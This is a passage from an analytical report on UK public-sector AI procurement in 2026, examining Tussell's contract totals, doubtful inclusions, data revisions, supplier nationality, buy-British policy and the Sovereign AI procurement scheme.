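The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The other contracts are worth an average of about £1.3 million each.

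The supplier rankings also limit how many other very large awards there can be. The National Physical Laboratory is tenth, with £111 million, so any company with a single contract above that amount should be in the top ten. The contracts already identified account for almost all of the totals for Microsoft, KPMG, Hochtief and Init, and for all but about £9 million of EY's. Most of LGC's total seems to come from a missing decimal point. Only Palantir, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise could therefore have won another AI contract of more than £111 million in 2026. Palantir's total presumably includes its £240.6 million defence contract. If Tussell counted that contract in 2026 instead of 2025, it would be the third-largest award of the year, ahead of York's.

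### What the smaller contracts buy

Some of the smaller contracts are much more clearly about AI. For example, DSIT is paying the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million, excluding VAT, to set up the Centre for AI Measurement and run it for four years. The centre will develop new ways of testing AI systems and study how to measure their performance, focusing on the most capable ones. It will also help companies create products and services for AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as it should.

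DSIT's targets on Find a Tender require the centre to produce at least three research outputs a year and to take part in at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. The 19-month civil service training contracts are worth 36 times as much as the centre's whole four-year programme.

DSIT is also paying for research into AI tutors. DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* describes up to eight identical research and development contracts. The Procurement Act exempts some kinds of research, including these contracts, but DSIT published notices for them anyway. Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* names one supplier, Medly AI, and gives a value of £2.4 million. If that is the limit for all eight contracts, each is worth £300,000.

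In health, Contracts Finder (2026) lists a £4 million contract with Veracity OSI UK for advice on AI and future software. It runs from February 2026 to March 2029. The buyer appears to be the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, judging by its address and the work on "Innovative Devices". The buyer awarded the contract on 12 December 2025 but published the award in February 2026, so this is another contract whose year depends on which date is used.

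KPMG also signed a much smaller contract with a public body on 2 February 2026, worth £10,450, for a single learning event on using AI in financial management, according to Find a Tender. The four-day contract was entirely about AI, unlike the £319 million one.

Some purchases support AI without including any software. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Data Facility (AIDF) Main Contractor Appointment* (2026) is a March notice for a contractor to lay a concrete base for a modular data centre, connect it to services and put up security fencing. The facility has "AI" in its name, so the filter should pick up the contract once the university awards it. It is reasonable to count this work as part of the cost of AI, since the computers need to be housed, but it is a very different purchase from a tutoring tool.

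Software licences are hard to find in the tracker. Horton (2026) reported in *HMRC signs £175m Quantexa deal to build “sovereign” AI and data platform* that HMRC was rolling out 29,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. But the Met Office supercomputer accounts for nearly all of Microsoft's total in the tracker. Either Tussell has recorded the Copilot licences under another supplier, such as a reseller, or it has not counted them, perhaps because HMRC bought them under a general Microsoft contract that does not mention AI.

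Quantexa's £175 million contract seems to be missing from the tracker. It would have put the company ninth among suppliers, just behind Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

Defence is another large gap. The rankings do not identify any particular Ministry of Defence award in 2026, and a keyword search is unlikely to find all the ministry's AI contracts because the ministry does not classify many of them as AI.

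The National Physical Laboratory, Medly AI, Veracity and KPMG finance event contracts total less than £20 million. LGC's £36.8 million laboratory contract may add to that. Most of the remaining £742 million is therefore unidentified. It could contain hundreds of real AI projects, or many more contracts like York's. There are examples of both, but they are too few, and too easy to find by searching for "AI", to show which is more common.

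### Tussell's categories

Tussell publishes a breakdown of what public bodies are buying, but it covers every contract since 2018, not just those from 2026. By November 2026 Piggott was using seven categories based on the government's AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, instead of technology themes such as image recognition.

| Category | What it covers | Piggott's example |
|---|---|---|
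| Compute & Infrastructure | Supercomputers, cloud services and other computing capacity | Microsoft's £1 billion supercomputer contract with the Met Office |
| Adoption & Deployment | Trying out AI and extending its use | Deloitte's £35 million contract with National Highways |
| Innovation & Frontier AI | Research and development | IBM's £13.5 million contract for generative AI projects at the Department for Work and Pensions |
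| Data Management & Enablement | Organising and sharing the data that AI systems need | Palantir's £182 million data platform for NHS England |
| Governance, Management & Regulation | Safe and ethical use of AI | Anmut Consulting's £25 million contract with National Highways |
| Skills & Workforce | Training staff to use AI | Kainos's £7.4 million contract with the Ministry of Defence |
| Market Confidence & Public Trust | Transparency, ethics and public engagement | None |

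Compute & Infrastructure and Adoption & Deployment are the two largest categories. Piggott points out that the Met Office contract makes up a substantial part of the first. He attributes the size of the second to caution, because many public bodies want to run trials before they commit much money. That may be true of many buyers, but his main example, a £35 million contract to support a data office, is large for a trial.

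It is also unclear which category includes the largest award of 2026, the KPMG and EY contracts for general civil service training. They would fit best under Skills & Workforce, but Piggott's example for that category is a contract worth about a sixtieth as much. He may have chosen the example before August, or ChatGPT may have put the training in another category. If the training is under Skills & Workforce, that category is worth at least £463 million, nearly all of it from these contracts.

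## Is 2026 a record, and how large is the sum?

On Tussell's published figures, 2026 is a record by both number and value, with more than two months of the year still to count. The record by number looks safe, but without the civil service training contracts and the Blackpool data centre concession, the total value for 2026 would be lower than in both 2025 and 2021.

| Period | Contracts | Value | Average contract |
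|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018–2024 | 1,150 | £2.44 billion | £2.1 million |
| 2025 | 520 | £1.18 billion | £2.3 million |
| 2026, to 12 October | 554 | £1.59 billion | £2.9 million |
| **Total** | **2,224** | **£5.21 billion** | **£2.3 million** |

Contract values varied widely over the first seven years. Piggott puts 2021 at £1.15 billion and 2024 at £582 million, which leaves about £710 million for the other five years, an average of roughly £140 million a year.

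The number of contracts has grown more steadily. In the March 2025 edition of the tracker, Piggott counted 32 contracts in 2018 and 306 in 2024, when the number rose by 43%. The 520 contracts in 2025 are 70% more than that 2024 count, although Tussell may have since added contracts to its 2024 total.

### The 2021 peak

Almost all of the 2021 peak came from one contract, the £1,033.7 million supercomputer contract that the Met Office signed with Microsoft on 9 April 2021. Without it, that year's total would be about £120 million.

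The Met Office (2020) had estimated the value at £854 million when it advertised the contract in February 2020, so the final figure was 21% higher. Three companies bid. The Met Office gave 60% of the marks for quality, 30% for cost and 10% for legal terms. Microsoft has to provide the computing as a service for ten years and replace the technology about halfway through. The Met Office can extend the contract by up to two years.

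This contract made 2021 the record year until 2025, which exceeded it by only £30 million. In February 2026, SUPC (2026) cited the tracker when it wrote that public sector spending on AI had reached "record levels in 2025". But the missing decimal point in LGC's Government Chemist contract overstated its value by £232 million, far more than 2025's lead. If Tussell's 2025 total still included this error, 2021 remained the record year until 2026.

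### Why the totals for past years change

Computing reported in July 2025 that the total for 2024 was £468 million. By November 2026, the 2024 figure had risen 24% to £582 million.

Late notices are one possible cause of the increase, since the details of a contract signed in December may not appear until January. But they probably explain only a small part of it, because Computing published its figure more than six months after the year ended in December, and nearly all of the rise came between July 2025 and February 2026. The total for 2025 rose by only about 1% between February and November 2026, from £1.17 billion to £1.18 billion, though larger additions and removals could have mostly offset each other.

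New keywords are a better explanation. When Tussell adds a company's name to its keyword list, it can find that company's contracts from every year since 2018, so a single addition could raise several past totals. Tussell seems to have added Init's London bus contract to its 2024 total during the summer of 2025, possibly for this reason.

Past totals can also fall. In September 2025, Horton reported that public bodies had awarded £3.45 billion of AI contracts between January 2018 and the end of July 2025. Computing's count for 2025 had reached £573 million by 15 July. Horton also mentioned 35 new contracts between June and July, worth £88 million. Even if public bodies awarded all of those after 15 July, that leaves about £2.8 billion for 2018 to 2024.

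The same seven years now add up to £2.44 billion. Unless Tussell gave Computing a narrower selection than the one in the tracker, it has since removed at least £350 million net from the total for those years. SUPC's figures from February 2026 also suggest a large removal. Its total of £4 billion up to January 2026, minus £1.17 billion for 2025, leaves £2.83 billion for 2018 to 2024 and January 2026 together. Tussell does not publish a list of its revisions, so readers cannot tell which contracts it removed.

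The total for 2024 has risen by at least £114 million since March 2025, when Piggott noted that the value of AI contracts "appeared to fall in 2024" and suggested that AI was getting cheaper as it became more common. Some or all of that fall may have come from contracts that Tussell had not yet counted, rather than from cheaper AI. The 2026 total is just as new and will probably change too.

### Testing the record by value

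The 2026 total is £360 million or £410 million higher than the 2025 total, depending on which of Tussell's two figures for 2026 is right. Without the £300 million Blackpool concession, 2026 would still be ahead, but it would fall behind 2025 without the training contracts, which are worth £456 million.

| Version of the totals | 2021 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | £1.15bn | £1.18bn | £1.54–1.59bn |
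| Without the Blackpool concession | £1.15bn | £1.18bn | £1.24–1.29bn |
| Without the training contracts | £1.15bn | £1.18bn | £1.08–1.13bn |
| Without either | £1.15bn | £1.18bn | £0.78–0.83bn |
| Without either, and with LGC's decimal point restored | £1.15bn | £0.95bn | £0.78–0.83bn |

In the last row, 2026 is still £110 million to £160 million behind 2025. This correction applies only if the tracker still includes the mistake.

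The table does not show that 2025 was the bigger year, because it removes the two most doubtful purchases from 2026 but only a typing mistake from 2025. The 2025 total may well include other contracts that have little to do with AI, such as those for the measurement laboratories. To rank the years fairly, someone with Tussell's full list would need to read every large notice from both years and apply the same test to each.

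The ranking also depends on how contracts are dated. The Ministry of Defence signed its £240.6 million Palantir contract two days before the end of December 2025, but the notice appeared in 2026. If Tussell counted the contract in 2025, moving it to 2026 would change the last row of the table to £0.71 billion for 2025 and £1.02 billion to £1.07 billion for 2026, reversing the order of the two years.

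Tussell's records give some reason to worry that contracts could be counted in the wrong year. Its database entry for the Met Office supercomputer starts the contract on 10 May 2021, when the notice appeared, rather than 9 April, when the Met Office signed it. Both dates are in the same year, so the 2021 total was unaffected, but a contract signed at the end of December could be counted in the following year.

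The 2026 total also covers only 285 days, while the 2025 total covers a full year. If public bodies kept awarding contracts at the same rate for the remaining 80 days, the 2026 total would rise from between £0.78 billion and £0.83 billion to between about £1.0 billion and £1.07 billion, slightly more than the corrected total for 2025. But a few large contracts make up so much of the value that the rate so far is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

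The 2021 total of £1.15 billion is higher than the adjusted totals for both later years, but it depends on the Met Office contract even more than the 2026 total depends on the training and Blackpool. Readers who don't think a weather supercomputer should count as AI can ignore 2021 altogether.

### The record by number

None of this affects the number of contracts much. Without the two training contracts and the Blackpool concession, 551 would remain, still more than the 520 in 2025. LGC's mistake changes only the value of a contract.

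Public bodies also reached 554 contracts in less time. They awarded an average of 1.9 AI contracts a day in 2026, up 36% from 1.4 a day in 2025. At the 2026 rate, the full-year total would be about 710.

This is fairly good evidence that more public bodies are buying things they describe as AI, but weaker evidence about how much AI they are buying. KPMG's £319.2 million training contract counts as one contract, and so would its £10,450 learning event. The count could also rise because officials and suppliers mention AI more often when describing ordinary software.

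The average value per contract rose from £2.3 million in 2025 to £2.9 million in 2026. Without the training and Blackpool contracts, the 2026 average falls to £1.5 million, which is below the 2025 average of £1.8 million once LGC's missing decimal point is restored. So public bodies may have signed more contracts in 2026, but not typically larger ones.

### Why the total is not a year's spending

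Spreading three of the large contracts evenly over their terms shows roughly how far a year's awards can differ from a year's spending.

| Contract | Counted by Tussell | Term | Share falling in 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Met Office supercomputer | £1,034 million in 2021 | Ten years from 2022 | £103 million |
| Civil service training | £456 million in 2026 | September 2026 to March 2028 | £96 million |
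| University of York online degrees | £92 million in 2026 | June 2026 to June 2031 | £11 million |

The training and York contracts add £548 million to the total of awards for 2026, and the Met Office contract adds nothing. When the value of each contract is spread over its term, the three come to £210 million for 2026, and the Met Office contract has the largest share. For the training contract, £288 million falls in 2027 and £72 million in the first three months of 2028.

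Actual payments will not be this even. Microsoft has to replace the Met Office's technology after about five years, so the cost may be concentrated around the original installation and the replacement.

This method fails completely for the Blackpool concession. Its Find a Tender notice lists both a three-year term, which would mean £100 million a year, and a 2099 end date, which would mean about £4 million a year. Neither figure is public spending, because Hochtief is investing the money.

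Spreading each contract's value over its term would also make the yearly series much smoother. The 2021 peak would disappear, and each year from 2022 onwards would include about £100 million for the Met Office. Spending could then keep growing for several years after awards had stopped growing, as contracts from 2025 and 2026 got under way. To do this for the whole tracker, Tussell would need reliable start and end dates for every contract. Its entry for the supercomputer ends in April 2031, but the Met Office describes a service lasting until 2032. The entry also lists the contract as non-renewable, although the notice allows an extension.

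### How it compares with all public procurement

The UK public sector spent £461 billion on procurement in the financial year 2025–26, according to HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* (2026). Of this, £344 billion went on day-to-day goods and services and £117 billion on capital items such as buildings and equipment. The £1.59 billion of AI contracts equals about 0.3% of that total.

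Ministers often use a rounder number. Chris Ward, a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in April 2026 that the country spends around £400 billion a year on procurement, according to Westminster Brief's *Government procurement strategy*. The £1.59 billion of AI contracts is about 0.4% of that.

Both percentages only indicate scale, because they divide the lifetime value of new contracts by one year's spending on all contracts, old and new. But AI contracts are still a small part of procurement. Total procurement spending grew by £23 billion between 2024–25 and 2025–26, an increase almost 15 times the AI total.

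### How it compares with spending on IT

Information technology is a more useful comparison, but the official figures are older and less exact. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that the public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. Around £5 billion of this went on permanent staff rather than procurement, leaving about £21 billion. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) used a lower figure of at least £14 billion a year for digital programmes and technology, based on independent estimates.

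| Yearly spending | Amount | £1.59 billion as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| All procurement, 2025–26 | £461 billion | 0.3% |
| Digital technology and data, 2023 | £26 billion | 6% |
| The same, without permanent staff | £21 billion | 8% |
| National Audit Office's minimum | £14 billion | 11% |

The range from 6% to 11% is wide mostly because the government knows so little about its own IT spending. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report published in June by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, still relied on the £26 billion estimate. The committee wanted every department and public body to disclose its digital spending each year, and the Treasury to publish the results with its main spending statistics. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State told the committee that this spending "is not particularly comprehensively mapped".

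These shares also overstate how much of IT spending goes to AI, because general training for civil servants and building a data centre would not normally count as a department's IT spending. Excluding those two purchases leaves £0.83 billion, about 4% of the £21 billion.

Tussell has made its own comparison using only contract awards, not payments. In March 2025, Piggott compared £2.4 billion of AI contracts with the £134 billion of IT services and software contracts that public bodies had awarded from 2018 to 2024. He put the share at roughly 1.7% and concluded that the excitement about AI had not yet reached public procurement "in a meaningful way". Six months later, Horton reported a share of 2.5%, but part of the increase arose because the AI total now included contracts up to July 2025, while the £134 billion still stopped at the end of 2024. With the current AI total of £2.44 billion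 for 2018 to 2024, the share is 1.8%.

The £134 billion averages about £19 billion a year. If public bodies awarded IT contracts worth a similar amount in 2026, the £1.59 billion would be about 8% of the total, or 4% without the training and Blackpool contracts. Even the lower figure is more than double the earlier share, so AI seems to have become a larger part of public IT buying. The size of the increase depends on how much IT contracts have grown since 2024, and Tussell's AI pages don't include a matching figure for that.

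### How it compares with the United States

US federal contracts show a much larger gap between their potential value and what the government has committed to pay. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, counted 1,743 AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion. Agencies had obligated, or formally committed, only $7.2 billion of this, about 8%. In the researchers' 2024 data, agencies had committed $675 million of a potential $4.6 billion, about 15%.

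The potential value includes options that agencies may never use and orders they may never place. Most of it comes from contracts in which the final cost depends on later orders or on the supplier's expenses. The UK training contracts are similar because departments will order courses as they need them. The US researchers can report both the committed and potential amounts, while Tussell's tracker has only the contract value. The committed amount in the UK is probably also lower than the £1.59 billion total, but the American 8% shouldn't be applied to it because many UK contracts are for a fixed piece of work.

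The two counts also cover different periods. The American figures for "2026" include contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, about two and a half years, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, an analysis by the same researchers. Tussell's 2026 total covers just over nine months.

The American and British counts also cover different buyers. The American count includes only the federal government, leaving out states, cities and local transport authorities, whose British equivalents account for some of the largest contracts in Tussell's tracker. Defence makes up 98.9% of the American potential value, while Tussell's tracker probably misses many British defence contracts.

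Brookings' method for finding contracts was similar to Tussell's, at least at first. *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the first study in the series, searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 663 contracts over five years, of which only 504 had a dollar value. Tussell also searches titles and includes the names of products and companies, which should bring in more contracts.

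Excluding defence, US federal agencies had 424 AI contracts over two and a half years, with a potential value of about $1 billion. The British total for nine months is larger, probably because it includes local bodies, a data centre paid for by its builder, and nearly half a billion pounds of general staff training.

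## Who sells AI to the public sector, and how much goes to British firms?

Ten suppliers hold about £3.5 billion of the £5.2 billion in AI contracts that Tussell has counted since 2018. Four of them are American technology companies, with £2.1 billion between them. Piggott gives these totals:

| Supplier | Total since 2018 | Main business | Headquarters |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Microsoft | £1.03 billion | Software and cloud computing | US |
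| Palantir | £670 million | Data analysis software | US |
| KPMG | £320 million | Accounting and consulting | UK |
| Hochtief | £300 million | Construction | Germany |
| LGC | £284 million | Laboratory science | UK |
| Init | £259 million | Public transport technology | Germany |
| IBM | £247 million | Software and IT services | US |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | £176 million | Servers and supercomputers | US |
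| EY | £146 million | Accounting and consulting | UK |
| National Physical Laboratory | £111 million | Measurement science | UK |

None of the ten began as an AI model developer, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Hochtief and Init each got almost all of their total in the table from a single contract, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise probably did too. Its £176 million exactly matches the value of the AI contracts that Piggott lists under a national framework for servers and storage. The company built the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, which the tracker lists as a buyer with £189 million of contracts.

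Palantir has a wider spread of public sector work. Its Ministry of Defence contract and NHS England data platform are together worth about £423 million, and its other public sector contracts are worth almost £250 million.

### How Tussell decides where a supplier is from

Tussell classifies suppliers by the country of their ultimate owner, or by the location of their headquarters if it can't identify that country. It starts with data from FAME, a commercial company database, and corrects it by hand. A contract with Palantir's British subsidiary therefore counts as American, even if everyone working on it lives in London.

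On this basis, UK suppliers have won just under £2.2 billion since 2018 and US suppliers £2.28 billion. That leaves about £0.7 billion for suppliers from all other countries, of which Hochtief and Init won £559 million.

LGC is the hardest of the ten to classify by nationality. It was a government laboratory until the 1990s and still has its headquarters near London, but private equity firms have owned it for years. In 2019 London-based Cinven and the French firm Astorg agreed to buy it from the American firm KKR. If Cinven and Astorg still own it, LGC has no single ultimate owner with an obvious nationality.

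Tussell seems to have counted LGC as British. The four American companies in the top ten account for all but about £157 million of the US total, and Hochtief and Init account for all but a similar amount of the total for other countries. Neither remainder is large enough to include LGC's £284 million or KPMG's £320 million. Both must be in the British total, unless Tussell counted Hochtief's British subsidiary as a British company, which would leave more room in the total for other countries.

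KPMG and EY are easier to classify than their worldwide brands suggest, because each operates in Britain as a partnership owned by its partners, within an international network. Tussell has presumably treated the two firms the same way.

### The American total

Microsoft, Palantir, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise hold about £2.12 billion, or 93% of the US total. The Met Office supercomputer makes up 45%.

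The remaining £157 million covers every other American company, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, over almost nine years. That looks like a large underestimate of how much American technology the public sector uses. Tussell's search can miss cloud computing and software licences, and if a British reseller sells an American company's AI assistant to a council, the contract counts as British.

A British consultancy can likewise win a contract to build an AI system and then pay an American company for the model and the computers that run it. Tussell cannot track this money, because award notices give the value of the main contract but not what the winner pays its suppliers.

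### The British total

KPMG, EY, LGC and the National Physical Laboratory account for £861 million, about 39% of the British total. None is mainly an AI company. More than half of the £861 million is for the civil service training contracts, and £232 million is probably the result of a missing decimal point in LGC's figure. The government owns the National Physical Laboratory, so its contracts are not sales by a private British company.

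The other £1.3 billion went to British suppliers that each received no more than £111 million, since any with more would be in the top ten. Some are AI companies. The Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) describes the Ministry of Defence's £12 million contract with Adarga, a start-up, for a military AI platform. Others in the tracker are consultancies, such as Anmut, which has a £25 million data contract with National Highways.

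So British AI companies have won at most £1.3 billion of the contracts in the tracker, and probably a good deal less. Tussell does not publish the actual figure.

### Why the gap narrowed

Piggott writes that US suppliers were ahead "by close to £1 billion" a few months before his November update. The gap has since shrunk by roughly £900 million, to a little over £80 million.

The training contracts account for about half of that. They added £456 million to the British total in August, but they replaced existing contracts with the same two firms, so no work moved from an American supplier to a British one.

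The other half is harder to explain with new contracts. Excluding the training contracts and the Blackpool concession, public bodies awarded at most £834 million of AI contracts to suppliers from all countries in roughly the first nine months of 2026. British firms would have had to win over £400 million more of this than American firms in only a few months.

Changes to old data are a more likely cause. Tussell's total for 2018 to 2024 seems to have fallen by several hundred million pounds after February 2026. If most of the contracts it removed belonged to American companies, that would explain much of the rest. Tussell could also have changed the nationality it records for a large supplier.

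The two totals are now so close that a single contract can change which country is ahead:

| Version of the totals | UK | US | Who leads |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| As published | £2.20bn | £2.28bn | US by £0.08bn |
| With HMRC's Quantexa contract | £2.37bn | £2.28bn | UK by £0.09bn |
| Without the training contracts | £1.74bn | £2.28bn | US by £0.54bn |
| Also with LGC's decimal point restored | £1.51bn | £2.28bn | US by £0.77bn |
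| Also without the Met Office supercomputer | £1.51bn | £1.25bn | UK by £0.26bn |

The British figures are slightly too high because Piggott's total is "just under" £2.2 billion. VAT also makes the British side look larger by comparison, because the training contracts include £76 million of it, nearly the size of the remaining gap, while the much larger Met Office contract includes none.

Half of the narrowing comes from general staff training, and the other half may come from revisions. It is therefore poor evidence of the "momentum towards UK AI providers" that Piggott suggests could now accelerate.

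### The instruction to buy British

The policy began under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office said it would recognise shipbuilding, steel, energy infrastructure and AI as critical for national security. New guidance would prioritise British businesses in these industries when national security required it, according to Civil Service World's *Public interest test 'will end outsourcing by default' of government contracts*.

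In May, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, went further. She wrote to the cabinet, telling ministers to award government contracts in the four industries to British companies (Wingate, *Reeves tells ministers to award contracts in four key industries*). Eastern Eye reported that recent awards to Dutch and Danish firms had caused frustration inside government. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office could now intervene in major purchases, and Horton (2026) wrote in *UK Digital Procurement Roundup* that AI contracts would face more scrutiny from both.

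The formal guidance, Procurement Policy Note 025 (PPN 025), came out on 19 June and took effect immediately. Tussell's *PPN 025 explained* describes it as a request for buyers to help shape strategic markets rather than simply choose the strongest or cheapest bid.

The Procurement Act lets a public body set aside the usual rules when national security requires it. PPN 025 explains when departments can use this exemption in the four industries. The government also appointed a "sector lead" in each of the main departments involved to oversee upcoming purchases and help ministers decide when to use the exemption.

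The guidance is milder than Reeves's letter. In the accompanying announcement, *Government procurement to prioritise national security*, ministers accepted that allies will "often have suppliers well-placed to help us meet our security needs". A department that follows the guidance could still choose an American company.

According to the same announcement, British firms had won £5 billion of new contracts across all industries since March. The examples included AI tools to help HMRC find tax errors and £1.8 million for six British organisations developing AI tutors. Those six would receive an average of £300,000 each, the same amount as if DSIT's £2.4 million tutoring programme were split equally eight ways.

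### Burnham's changes

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and kept the policy. On 21 July he promised to use "public procurement to back British industry". First Secretary of State Haigh (2026) quoted that promise in an August letter to two parliamentary committee chairs. She called the previous government's guidance important but wrote that ministers had to go "further and faster".

Her main change is that, from 1 January 2027, central government departments and their agencies will have to give social value 20% of the marks when scoring bids for purchases above £5 million, and 10% for those between £1 million and £5 million. Social value here mostly means jobs and skills in local communities. Companies can gain more marks by offering local jobs that pay more than the law requires, according to the UK government's *Government orders that public spending must back British jobs and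 skills*.

Suppose an American and a British company bid for an AI contract. The American company scores 90 out of 100 for price and quality, and the British one scores 80. These marks count for 80% of the result, so the American company leads by 8 points. Social value counts for the other 20%, so to win, the British company has to score over 40 marks more than its rival out of 100 on social value.

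That is possible but difficult, particularly because the new scoring rewards work done in Britain regardless of who owns the company, so the American company can also promise to hire people in Leeds.

It also leaves out many of the buyers in the tracker. The scoring rules would apply to the Cabinet Office's training contracts if it awarded them in 2027, but not to contracts from Blackpool Council or the University of York. Haigh is preparing a revised National Procurement Policy Statement to extend the approach to the wider public sector.

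The Ministry of Defence announced a separate rule for defence contracts in *Defence contracts to prioritise British jobs and skills* (2026). Overseas firms that win these contracts will have to invest some of the benefits in the UK. The ministry could still buy from Palantir, but the rule could make Palantir offer more British investment in return.

### What will count as a British supplier?

Piggott says a "redefinition of domestic suppliers" is due in 2027 but gives no details. The choice of definition could affect Tussell's totals more than any change in what public bodies buy.

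If every company registered in the UK counts as British, foreign groups can qualify by setting up a subsidiary there. Hochtief Data Centre Partner UK, which won the Blackpool concession, might then count as British. A test based on the ultimate owner, like Tussell's, would exclude it. The June announcement described the winners of the £5 billion as "British founded-firms", which is a third test. Google DeepMind would pass it, because it was founded in London before Google bought it.

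The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, prefers a broader test. Its *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026) advises the Ministry of Defence to consider employment, financing, investment and supply chains as well as ownership and location, and to ask where the benefits will go if a company grows. This is sensible, but it would be much harder to apply than a simple rule, because officials can look up a company's registered address in a few minutes but would mostly be guessing where it will employ people in ten years.

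The manufacturers' group Make UK has asked for a better definition of a British-based business. The trade union Prospect is working with the government and industry to define a "sovereign" company in defence.

### How the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme works

The government also has a scheme only for British companies, the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme. It launched on 31 August 2026 with £100 million, and the Autumn Budget added £80 million. Sovereign AI, a government programme that also invests in start-ups, runs the scheme.

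1. Sovereign AI and a public body choose a problem. The first four competitions cover NHS productivity, more efficient AI computing, connecting AI to defence systems, and testing the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.
2. British AI start-ups and small or medium-sized companies apply. Their technology must be past early research but still need a chance to prove itself.
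3. The government awards research and development contracts to the winners. It can pay part of the money upfront, so that a company does not need large cash reserves to take part.
4. The companies develop their products and test them in real public services or military settings.
5. They keep the intellectual property, meaning the rights to what they have created, and can sell it to other customers in Britain and abroad.

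HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) says the scheme differs from an ordinary purchase because small companies often lack the turnover, cash or track record to win public contracts against larger rivals. Businesses made similar complaints to the CMA, including that bidding takes so much time that some capable firms may stop trying.

Founders and investors also told the CMA that winning a major early customer could transform a company's chances of raising money. They stand to gain from more government contracts, but the claim is plausible because a contract brings in revenue without requiring the founders to sell shares, and it gives investors some evidence that the product is useful.

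The government announced the first two winners on 2 December. Arondite, a defence technology company, received £3.1 million and Doubleword, which makes software for running AI models, received £2 million. The two amounts total less than 3% of the £180 million.

Arondite will extend Cobalt, a platform that parts of the armed forces already use to coordinate missions. The aim is to let the Ministry of Defence replace one company's AI model with another's without rebuilding the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

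Doubleword's 18-month project is called His Majesty's Token Service. A token is a small piece of text, and AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens a model processes. The project will give government access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hosted on computers in Britain. The company hopes to halve the cost of each unit of output. It will also help officials test these models on real government work against closed ones hosted overseas (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*).

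Earlier in 2026, Doubleword tripled the efficiency of running AI models on Isambard-AI, using only software. But British technology is hard to separate from foreign technology, as the computer came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and uses Nvidia chips, and both companies are American. Running a model in Bristol gives the government more control over its data and access, but the government still depends on American hardware.

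### The £146.8 million hardware purchase

Four days later, the government announced a much larger purchase aimed at that problem. It will buy £146.8 million of AI hardware from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, three British companies developing alternatives to the graphics chips that run most AI systems. Some of the approaches they are exploring use light, which could greatly reduce electricity use.

The purchase is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it is ready for sale. The promise gives the company and its investors more confidence that the finished product will have a buyer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) calls the deal the first of its kind and estimates that it will create 450 jobs.

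The hardware will go into the AI Research Resource, a group of powerful computers for researchers and public bodies. The first phase to include it should start in early 2028, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). The government has not said how it will divide the money among the three companies. It had budgeted £150 million, as part of a plan to spend up to £400 million on specialised chips.

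The government has also invested in two of its new suppliers. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in a funding round announced in August, and in Fractile in November, alongside the state-owned British Business Bank. Buying from these companies should make the government's shares more valuable, which could benefit taxpayers but also gives officials a reason to keep supporting a supplier whose chips disappoint. Buying from three companies reduces that risk. The CMA similarly recommends that the defence ministry support several credible challengers instead of depending on one favourite.

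The £1.59 billion total stops at 12 October and includes none of these awards. If Tussell later adds the hardware purchase, that alone could put British suppliers ahead of American ones. Even so, the hardware purchase and the £180 million scheme add up to about £327 million, only slightly more than KPMG's training contract.

### The science committee's warning

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee argued for reducing dependence on foreign suppliers in two reports in the summer of 2026. The first, in June, was mostly about digital government. In it, the committee said the public sector relied too heavily on Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and that the government was "worryingly comfortable" with this.

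The committee was concerned about lock-in, where changing supplier is so expensive or disruptive that even an unhappy customer stays. The supplier can then charge more or improve its product less. The committee also worried about security, since an adversary could exploit the country's dependence on a few foreign companies.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee considered Palantir the most worrying example. They urged the government to use a break clause in 2027 to end the company's NHS data platform contract early, then either build a replacement itself or find a British supplier. The committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) also quotes the chair, Chi Onwurah, who wants ministers to support domestic alternatives "through smarter procurement".

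A stronger example for the committee came on 12 June, when the US government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. The interruption showed that a friendly government could suddenly cut off access to an American AI system.

The committee used the restrictions as evidence in its July report, *Science diplomacy* (2026) (Saran, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, 2026). The MPs warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Onwurah called for a realistic plan to develop sovereign capabilities in critical areas.

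The committee wants ministers to decide which parts of AI technology matter most, rather than have Britain build every part itself, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. When Onwurah presented the report to the Commons, she welcomed the technology secretary's recent emphasis on advanced models, chips and computing power, and asked for more clarity of that kind (transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*).

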